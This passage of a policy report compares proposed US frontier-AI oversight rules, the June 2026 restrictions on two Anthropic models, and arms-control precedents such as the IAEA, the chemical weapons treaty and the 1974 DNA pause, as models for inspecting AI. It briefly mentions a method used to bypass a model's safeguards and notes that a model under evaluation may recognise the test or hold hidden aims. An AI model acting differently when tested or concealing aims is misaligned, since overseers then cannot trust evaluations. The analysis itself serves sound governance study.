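| Who examines them | The company and an independent evaluator | The government, if the company agrees | The company and an auditor; for the largest companies, also a licensed verifier | The company; in Illinois an auditor also checks compliance from 2028 |
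| Power to stop a release | Several options, some requiring a court | None | The Secretary of Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent | None |
| Maximum penalty | Rises with worldwide revenue | None | $1 million a day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order | $1 million per violation in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |

The difference between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP matters because, according to Sam McCandlish's account of Anthropic's training runs, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall outside the FRONTIER Act. The regulator could not correct this, since the bill allows it to raise the threshold but not lower it.

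### The restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to customers worldwide on 9 June 2026. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, researchers at Amazon then used it to obtain information about carrying out a cyberattack. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department barring all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and the more powerful Mythos 5 without a licence. The ban included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company could not separate foreign users from Americans at short notice, so it switched off both models for everyone.

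Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) gives the company's side. Officials had described to Anthropic a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It warned that withdrawing models over such narrow weaknesses would "essentially halt all new model deployments" in the industry.

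The department relied on export law. Its officials can tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports, and they had often done so for sales of chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department took two new steps by treating an AI model itself as controlled technology and access over the internet as an export. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, it had said that remote access to software was not an export, and Congress was still considering a bill to give it the power to control such access. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued to have the directive set aside.

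On 26 June the department let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It ended the restrictions on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The safeguards sent some cybersecurity requests to a weaker model, and users complained that they also impaired ordinary programming tasks and answers to basic biology questions.

Other companies also had to delay the wide release of their models. Mayer Brown reports that on 26 June another developer said it had shown its next models to the government and, at officials' request, would release them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with them. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes a similar preview of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, which became widely available in July, and calls it "government-mandated". Neither delay was based on a compulsory review procedure that Congress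 had passed. In practice, the government was deciding when some models could go on sale, though the executive order had not given it that power.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* adds that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

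The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met a government task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor to do the same. Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that missing the deadline carries no penalty. Minimum standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards follow in January, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The companies will therefore choose their auditors before there are settled standards for the controls those auditors will examine.

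### Whether approval would protect the largest companies

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation. *Fable's Return and Fallout* warns that government control of releases would end with only a small number of models getting through. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rules it proposes. It already writes risk reports and gives outside evaluators access, so the rules would cost it less than they would cost a competitor that does neither.

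Anthropic's revenue and spending tests partly address the burden on newcomers by exempting small companies. But a company could build a dangerous model and still be too small for the tests to cover, and this safety gap will grow as training becomes cheaper. A rule that covered every capable model would close the gap but bring back the burden on newcomers. The FRONTIER Act compromises by giving small developers lighter duties, such as publishing a report on each new model.

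Industries can also influence weak rules. The review period in the executive order shrank from 90 days to 30 after companies objected, even though the review was voluntary. Capture does not always help the whole industry. The June restrictions began with a complaint from Amazon, which sells its own AI models. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so the complaint was not simply an attack on a rival. But under a vague standard, any company could try to have a competitor's model withdrawn.

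Industry capture of the evaluators may be a greater danger than capture of the agency, because there will be few evaluators and even fewer customers. The bill would require verifiers to disclose their funding and prove their independence from the industry. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the company had ignored its advice. But the bill would also shield verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, which removes one reason to be careful.

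### Tests and evaluators that do not yet exist

Anthropic concedes that no mature system of independent evaluation exists. OpenAI published its own proposal eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that most of what would make OpenAI's proposal work "has yet to be built", including definitions of the thresholds and institutions to carry out the assessments. Governments would have to do much of that work.

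Extensive testing did not settle whether Fable 5's safeguards were good enough. Before the release, Anthropic, American and British officials, and several private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, and none found a method that defeated them broadly. Within three days of the release, the American government had decided that a narrower method was dangerous enough to justify restrictions. Anthropic does not dispute that such methods exist, and thinks that no developer can yet prevent them all. Officials and the company disagreed about how much failure was acceptable, and more testing could not have resolved that without an agreed limit.

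Supporters of regulation reply that a requirement creates demand for better tests. Under the July bill, applicants for a verifier's license would propose their own methods and have to keep them up to date, so Congress would not have to write tests into law. The government would have 180 days to issue licensing rules, but it could license a verifier only if its whole plan was adequate to ensure that the models it assessed were acceptably safe. METR's reviews of Anthropic suggest that nobody can yet promise this for the most capable models. The duty to hire a verifier would start a year after the government licensed the first verifier with room for clients. If the regulator applied the licensing standard strictly, it might license nobody, and the duty would never begin.

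A weaker requirement would avoid this problem. Anthropic would have evaluators begin by reviewing the company's evidence and explaining where they disagree, as METR already does. These reviews would improve public knowledge of the risks but would not show that a model was safe, so they could support a disclosure rule long before they could support a true approval requirement.

### Evaluators who cannot stop a release

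Neither the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal nor the one in Anthropic's could block a model, although the Institute for Security and Technology treats this limit on OpenAI's evaluator as the main difference between the two plans. Anthropic's evaluator would report to an agency that might have the power to block a model. The auditors under the White House Accord will have no such agency to report to.

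There are good reasons to separate evaluating a model from deciding whether to block its release. A private evaluator that could stop a product worth billions of dollars would face heavy pressure from its client, and voters could not remove it. But separation works only if someone has to respond to a bad finding. American air accident investigators, for example, cannot ground an aircraft, but the FAA must answer their recommendations.

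Under the FRONTIER Act, a company must say how it will respond to a verifier's recommendations, and the verifier's opinion goes to the government. The bill sets no penalty for a company that truthfully reports that it will do nothing, though later regulations could require corrections. The government can order a halt only if the catastrophic risk is "present or impending". That standard covers a model that is helping someone plan an attack, but it may not cover one that might have hidden aims and has done nothing wrong so far. Anthropic's test, a "significant risk" of catastrophe, would allow earlier action.

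### Federal law in place of state law

AI companies and the Trump administration want a single federal standard so that companies do not face different rules in every state. The July bill would stop states from imposing new requirements on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws such as consumer protection law. State attorneys general could also receive federal incident reports and sue developers that broke the federal rules.

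For the largest companies, the bill is stricter than any of the three state laws, so replacing those laws would not necessarily weaken regulation. A bigger problem is that the limit on state law has no start date of its own and would apply as soon as the bill became law, while developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks and longer to hire a verifier. The word "new" also makes it unclear whether California could keep enforcing S.B. 53 in the meantime. Corsummit (2026) reports that the June draft would have displaced state laws for three years. The July bill sets no end date, so states could not fill a gap if Congress failed to update the law.

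Anthropic would accept federal rules replacing state law only if they were at least as strict as the strongest measures in its framework, and only on the specific subjects they covered. The July bill does not meet that standard because its compute threshold is ten times the framework's. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026), the advocacy group ARI also preferred the bill to the June draft but did not accept it as written.

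### Political favouritism

The government could use a power to block models to punish companies it dislikes. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide a model that the military could use for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. When the Commerce Department restricted only Anthropic's models four months later, some observers suspected retaliation, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The department had not published its order or its reasons.

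Anthropic's claim that other models could do the same things supports the suspicion. But Amazon had reported a specific problem with Fable 5, and two weeks later officials asked at least one other developer to hold back its models. Without knowing the government's reasons, outsiders cannot tell whether it would have treated another company the same way.

The FRONTIER Act addresses this more directly than any other proposal. The secretary would have to identify the danger, tell Congress within three days and publish final orders. At a hearing, the government would have to show that the evidence supported its order. No official, including the president, could use another law to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make it harder to repeat the events of June, though officials could still try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as the risk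 of foreign espionage.

The protection is weakest at the start. The secretary, a political appointee, could overrule the department's AI safety official. In an emergency, the secretary could issue a provisional order without warning. Until a final order followed, a court could review it only if the company argued that the law itself was unconstitutional. The company could ask for a hearing, but the department would run it and could take 30 days to decide. A provisional order could last 45 days. The restrictions on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under this bill the government could have imposed and lifted them before a judge could consider whether they were justified.

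## Earlier treaties and research pauses, and how they held up

Supporters of an international halt to superintelligence often point out that governments have restricted dangerous technologies before. Inspectors have kept track of nuclear material since the 1960s, and states have destroyed all the chemical weapons they declared. But the Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining a treaty against them. How well each agreement held up depended largely on what it banned and whether outsiders could detect violations.

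### The Baruch Plan of 1946

In early 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, an American board that included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer proposed giving an international "Atomic Development Authority" a worldwide monopoly on most important nuclear work. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, the plan relied more on owning the plants and materials needed for bombs than on inspecting other people's plants. The authority would also do research, because the board thought an agency that only enforced rules would not know enough to recognise new threats, according to a history from Los Alamos National Laboratory.

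Bernard Baruch, the American negotiator, presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June and added "immediate and certain" penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would hand over its knowledge and weapons in stages as the controls took effect. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning nuclear weapons first and setting up measures to enforce the ban afterwards. His plan would have required the Americans to give up their bombs before anyone could check on the Soviet Union, whereas Baruch's would have required the Soviets to stop their own programme while the Americans still had bombs.

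Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's proposals on 31 December, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan.

Softer terms would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. Documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin agreed in November 1946 to offer permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where he had a veto. In August 1945 he had begun a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The United States also kept building bombs during the talks, and the Soviet Union tested its first in 1949.

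The episode has become a standard case in the study of AI treaties, for example in Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). One lesson in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements* is that a very disruptive technology and a sense of international crisis can turn radical proposals into official policy. But by 1946 the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown what the new weapon could do, and a future technology may give no such demonstration before governments have to act. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) concludes that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. Governments did turn to partial measures, and founded the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957.

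### How the IAEA counts nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China keep nuclear weapons. The other members promise never to acquire them and to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material. In return, they get access to civilian nuclear technology, and the five nuclear states promise to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built nuclear weapons.

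The inspection system, called safeguards, works like an audit. A plant adds what it received to its opening stock of nuclear material and subtracts what it shipped out. The result should match what inspectors find. They weigh and sample the material, put seals on containers and leave cameras running between visits. The IAEA glossary of safeguards terms lists ways a state might cheat, such as falsifying records, replacing fuel with dummies, or borrowing material from another plant for the day of the inspection.

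The agency plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material that might be enough to make a bomb. It aims to detect a loss sooner if the material could be turned into bomb parts quickly.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Goal for noticing a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
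| The same materials as pure compounds | As above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | As above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Inspectors should be able to detect missing nuclear material in roughly the time a state needs to turn it into weapon parts, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA’s Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Detection takes longer than that for material already in metal form, so a well-prepared state could finish the parts before an inspector noticed the loss. Measurement error also limits detection. If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, up to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, could go missing without being detected by measurement. Inspectors at such plants therefore also need cameras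 and more frequent measurements.

The quantities are partly political. The US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, calculates that adopting 4 kg would require the agency to inspect about twice as often, at its members' expense. The IAEA reports that it carried out more than 3,000 inspections at over 1,300 facilities in 2024. It concluded that all nuclear material in 75 states was in peaceful use. For most other states, it could conclude this only for the material they had declared.

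### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and secretly tried to build a bomb in the 1980s. IAEA inspectors visited the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad twice a year, but the areas Iraq had declared occupied little more than a quarter of the site. After the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council ordered Iraq to admit inspectors almost anywhere. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes what followed. The first team found wrecked buildings stripped of equipment. American reconnaissance photographs then showed Iraqis digging up large discs, which turned out to be magnets for enriching uranium. When guards stopped the second team at the gates of a military camp, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Their colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles carrying the equipment.

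Iraq then admitted to three methods of enrichment and nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium. It had also planned to divert all its highly enriched uranium, which the IAEA was already inspecting, after the routine visit of November 1990 and turn it into metal for a weapon by April, according to the Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb*. Inspectors visited every six months, so they would probably have returned too late.

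According to an IAEA statement published by the Acronym Institute, inspectors had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme by the time they left in December 1998. They had needed foreign intelligence, Iraq's military defeat and the threat of further sanctions. The lasting reform was the Additional Protocol of 1997, under which states give the IAEA more information and access to places they have not declared as nuclear sites. The protocol is voluntary, and it was in force in 137 states in 2024.

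In North Korea, the inspectors found the cheating themselves. The government told them in 1992 that it had separated plutonium from used fuel only once, in 1990. The IAEA reported that samples of the plutonium and the waste did not match that account and suggested there was undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused access to two suspected waste sites. The IAEA's governing board referred the case to the Security Council in April 1993, and the council called on North Korea to comply. A deal with the United States froze the known plutonium plants from 1994 until late 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. It left the NPT in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006, according to the IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards*. The treaty lets any member leave on three months' notice if it states which "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

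Iran remained a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but inspectors have lost track of its most dangerous material. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The inspectors withdrew, and Iran suspended cooperation. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) put Iran's stock just before the attacks at 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, or about ten significant quantities. The IAEA aims to detect the loss of one significant quantity within a month, but by November it had not checked the stock for five months.

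In May 2026 the NPT review conference failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final statement. American diplomats insisted on a passage about Iran, and Iran objected that the text no longer condemned the attacks, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). A single regional dispute also prevented agreement at the two previous conferences, according to Goodman's *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (2026). The divisions remained six months later, according to Khotcholava's *The fault lines that persist six months on* (2026).

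Only nine states have nuclear weapons today, though President John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that there might be 15 to 25 by the 1970s. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) in 1991. The NPT is only part of the reason so few states have the bomb, because many relied on American or Soviet protection and bombs were expensive. But inspections helped neighbours such as Brazil and Argentina trust each other enough to stop preparing for the other to build a bomb.

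### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997 and bans the development, production, possession and use of chemical weapons. Unlike the NPT, it makes no exception for great powers. Its 193 members declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, mostly Russian and American, and had destroyed all of it by July 2023. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watched the destruction.

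The convention also covers private industry, since factories use some of the same ingredients to make pesticides, plastics and medicines. It sorts chemicals into three lists by danger and usefulness. A company that makes or uses more than a set amount of a listed chemical must report it through its government. Inspectors may then visit, usually with two to five days' notice, to check that the plant is doing what the company says. A company can cover equipment or restrict access to protect trade secrets, provided it shows some other way that nothing is wrong. Chemical manufacturers helped develop these rules and tested them in practice inspections. In a normal year, the OPCW has inspected about 240 of nearly 5,000 industrial sites. At that rate, inspectors would visit an average site about once every 20 years, though they visit the more dangerous ones more often.

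The negotiators added challenge inspections to address suspicions about undeclared sites. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. The state may still delay the inspectors' entry to the site for several days and shield secrets unrelated to the convention.

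No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention. A country that requested one might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would look foolish if the inspectors found nothing, and could expect a demand for an inspection in return. A 1998 American law allows the president to refuse a challenge inspection on grounds of national security, although the convention does not permit this.

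Some members of the Chemical Weapons Convention cheated. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people, and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. OPCW investigators later concluded that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017 and 2018, and the other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. In 2018 attackers in England poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok nerve agent. Britain blamed Russia, which had announced the year before that it had finished destroying its chemical arsenal. The convention's general ban covered Novichok agents, although its lists did not yet include them. Britain asked the OPCW to confirm what the poison was but did not request a challenge inspection in Russia.

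The routine system has worked well for stocks and factories that states were willing to declare, but victims, hospitals and intelligence agencies, not the routine system, exposed the Syrian and Russian cases.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans developing, producing or stockpiling germs and toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, but it sets no quantity limits and has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may have a veto.

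President Richard Nixon gave up American germ weapons in 1969, partly because nuclear weapons made them unnecessary. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then enlarged its germ weapons programme. Much of the work took place in a network called Biopreparat, which officially made vaccines and medicines and employed tens of thousands of people at its height. Its scientists prepared anthrax and smallpox for use in war and tried to make other germs resistant to antibiotics. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, said that he and his colleagues believed the United States was hiding a similar programme.

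In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed infected meat. American officials suspected a leak but could not prove one, and some outside scientists accepted the Soviet explanation. In 1989 the Biopreparat director Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain and revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. By mapping the victims' locations, Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that most of them had been along a narrow line downwind of the laboratory. Russia, Britain and the United States agreed in 1992 to exchange visits, but the arrangement broke down and Russia never opened its main military laboratories.

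Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of American companies and defence laboratories. Both objections have some force. A fermenter can make vaccine one week and anthrax the next, and a weapons programme can start again from a single vial. But inspections would have made a programme with tens of thousands of employees riskier to run. The convention has helped to make germ weapons disreputable, and no state now openly admits to having them. However, it gave other governments no way to find out that the Soviet Union, one of its three sponsors, was building them.

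### The nuclear test moratorium and the treaty of 1963

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in November 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban. Each government announced its own suspension without signing an agreement. Large tests in the air were easy to detect from their shock waves and fallout. Scientists from both sides had recommended a network of about 180 monitoring stations to detect smaller and underground tests. American scientists soon found that small underground explosions were harder to distinguish from earthquakes than they had thought, and that a country could muffle a blast by setting it off in a large cavern.

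The three governments also had not agreed on what counted as a test. Scientists at Los Alamos carried out about 35 experiments with nuclear yields below the equivalent of half a pound of TNT, and American officials decided that these experiments were compatible with the moratorium.

In December 1959 President Dwight Eisenhower declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to give notice first. France, which had not joined the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during the crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it began two days later. It carried out more than 50 tests by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, at about 50 megatons. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviets had been getting ready while the talks continued. The first American test followed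 within about two weeks, but it was small and underground, and the United States did not test in the air again until April 1962.

The Soviets broke no treaty by resuming nuclear tests, and Eisenhower's declaration had left the Americans free to resume too. The moratorium held for nearly three years without inspectors because large-scale cheating would have been obvious. It could not prevent a government from secretly preparing tests and then withdrawing.

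Negotiations for a complete ban on nuclear tests stalled over inspections. By early 1963 the United States wanted seven a year on Soviet territory, and Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would allow three. That summer the negotiators dropped underground tests from the agreement and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It bans tests in the air, in space and under water. Each country relies on its own satellites, aircraft and instruments to check the others.

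That treaty has lasted. Its three original members stopped testing in the air, although radioactive gas sometimes escaped from their underground tests. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. People worldwide had worried about fallout in milk and children's teeth, and the treaty greatly reduced that danger. It did not stop weapons development. The United States carried out roughly 700 more tests underground, about twice as many as it had conducted before the treaty.

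### The recombinant DNA pause

By 1973 biologists could cut DNA from one organism and insert it into another. Some worried that they might accidentally give a common gut bacterium genes that caused cancer or defeated antibiotics. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would put new combinations of genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance into bacteria, and the other would insert DNA from animal viruses. They urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask for limits on most biology research.

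The letter had no legal force, and nobody inspected laboratories, but there is no well-documented breach during the pause. Few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew one another, and many depended on the same public funders. No company had a product to lose, and researchers could do other experiments while they waited.

In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They agreed to replace the pause with precautions that grew stricter with the estimated risk. The least dangerous experiments could go ahead in an ordinary laboratory, while others required sealed rooms or bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They agreed to keep postponing a few experiments, such as those with genes from highly dangerous germs. Lawyers at the meeting warned the scientists that they could be liable for accidents, which made some more willing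 to accept rules.

The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines in June 1976. They bound only laboratories with federal money, though companies mostly followed them voluntarily. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing to clone the insulin gene, broke the guidelines by using a piece of DNA before officials had certified it, and later destroyed the resulting material. The guidelines also allowed researchers to test the risk itself. Working under strict containment, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria and found that the DNA in this form was far less infectious than the virus. After such results officials relaxed the guidelines, and the feared epidemics did not occur.

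The 1974 pause on some recombinant DNA experiments succeeded partly because it was narrow and short, about seven months from the letter proposing it to the Asilomar conference. It did not affect secret military research, and in those same years the Soviet Union was setting up Biopreparat to apply genetic engineering to weapons. The AI companies that received the 2023 pause letter already had products and investors, and they did not pause.

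### Proposals for an "IAEA for AI"

OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, predicted that the world would eventually need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. The agency would cover any project above a certain level of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and set limits on how they used their models and rules for securing them. Companies could adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily before governments made it compulsory. Weaker models would need no licences or audits. But OpenAI opposed trying to stop superintelligence altogether. It thought this would require "something like a global surveillance regime" and might still fail.

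According to *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), the UN secretary-general was at first enthusiastic about an international AI agency, but member states were not, and their 2024 Global Digital Compact did not mention one. The paper finds no political support for anything as elaborate as the IAEA. Proposals have continued anyway. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) describes one by Robinson in which the United States and China would start negotiating immediately and set up a first version of the agency by 2028.

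Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes that national regulators do most of the regulating. They would first require advance notice of large training runs and might eventually require official approval. An International AI Agency would set common standards, check the national regulators and eventually inspect data centres. Like the IAEA, it would also promote peaceful uses. A "Secure Chips Agreement" would give states an incentive to participate by allowing only those with certified regulators to import advanced chips. Each chip would have an identity number in a registry, and inspectors would randomly check whether chips were where their owners claimed.

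Chips are in some ways easier to control than nuclear goods. Belfield notes that each sensitive good under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas one to three companies dominate many steps in making AI chips. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they need so much electricity and cooling. MIRI, a research institute that favours a halt, has drafted a US–China agreement that also relies on inspecting chips.

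An AI inspectorate would need its own version of the IAEA's "significant quantity", based on how many missing chips would be enough for a banned training run. Suppose the agreement banned unapproved runs of 10²⁵ FLOP, and inspectors wanted to notice any missing chips within a month. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, finishing a run in that time would take nearly 10,000 chips. If inspectors came only once a year, about 800 would be enough. The IAEA has used the same quantity for a given material for decades, but the number of chips would keep falling as training methods improved. If researchers cut the computing needed for the same capability to a third each year, fewer than 400 chips would be enough after three years, even with monthly inspections. Belfield concedes that the case for these institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or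 developers could train one model across many small sites. This is a practical problem because Anthropic has disclosed that it trained leading models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

The finished model is harder still to control.

| Inspector's task | Nuclear material | Chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the stock | Weigh and sample it | Check identity numbers | Copies are identical, and their number can change in minutes |
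| Notice a theft | The accounts do not balance | A chip is missing | Nothing is missing |
| Recognise a forbidden use | Measure enrichment and look for traces of other material | Learn what the chip is computing | Test the model, which may recognise the test |

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a thumb-sized drive. Sixteen H100 chips, or two servers' worth, have enough memory to run it. Controlling chips could therefore limit how many copies a thief ran, but could not stop the thief from running one. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) suggests logs of who obtains and uses AI models as a counterpart to nuclear accounting. These logs would cover people who use the official copy but miss anyone using a stolen one.

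Telling permitted from forbidden work is difficult even at a declared data centre, because the same chips can switch from running chatbots to training a dangerous model. Reactors also have civilian and military uses, but inspectors can track plutonium without learning much about a country's other industries. Belfield describes a method in which an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. If a chip does not return a solution in time, it may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but nothing about the computation. To learn more, inspectors would have to look at code, data or customers' requests, and governments and companies would fear spying. The OPCW's rules for protecting trade secrets are a better model than the IAEA's, though a chemical inspector can take a sample without copying the factory's most valuable product.

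*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that AI capabilities have no measurable equivalent of nuclear material, so an AI agency modelled on the IAEA would copy its form "without its epistemic foundation". In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), the Russian researcher Vadim Kozyulin also says such an agency is unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control. By contrast, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention as the strongest precedents for binding AI controls with inspections.

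The NPT is also a limited precedent because it mainly restricts states without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear states it recognizes have accepted only voluntary inspections of some civilian plants. A ban on superintelligence would have to bind the leaders, above all the United States and China, which can both veto Security Council action. The Baruch Plan would have bound the leading nuclear power and its main rival, but it failed. The chemical convention disarmed the two largest owners, but by then both regarded their stocks as more of a burden than an advantage. Few people in Washington or Beijing see AI that way. Belfield's chip agreement would put pressure on countries that import chips, but less on one that could make its own.

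*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that, where inspection is impractical, some scholars recommend building trust through norms, openness and contacts between experts. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have tried this since 1987 by exchanging yearly reports on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but for most of that time fewer than half of them submitted a report each year.

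## Calls and bills to prohibit superintelligence

In September 2026, lawmakers in the United States and Britain introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Each bill would apply only in its own country, though supporters of both also want an international agreement. A ban backed by prison sentences needs a definition that a court can apply. Drafting one is hard because some of the proposed wording may cover models that people already use.

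### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published the Statement on Superintelligence. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that the work will be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. A draft bill on data centres from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes both conditions.

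The 2023 letter asked for a six-month pause, but the Statement has no end date. It also doesn't specify who would decide that scientists agreed, or which country's public would have to consent. The 2023 survey of AI researchers suggests that scientific agreement is a long way off.

More than 800 people had signed the Statement when it appeared, and more than 100,000 had signed by the end of the year. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, the businessman Richard Branson, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. No head of a leading AI company signed, and neither did Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter.

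Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, publicly refused to sign the Statement. He thought it was too vague to become policy, and feared that once its conditions were met, only a government-run monopoly would be allowed to build superintelligence. Vagueness is a weaker objection to a petition than to a law, because signatories can agree on an aim before anyone drafts the rules. The Statement described superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. No current model does this, so someone could sign the Statement and still oppose the American bill, which would apply much sooner.

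### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced it on 23 September. It has five main parts:

- **A permanent ban.** Nobody may develop or deploy superintelligence. The Statement's two conditions are absent, so only a new law could lift the ban.
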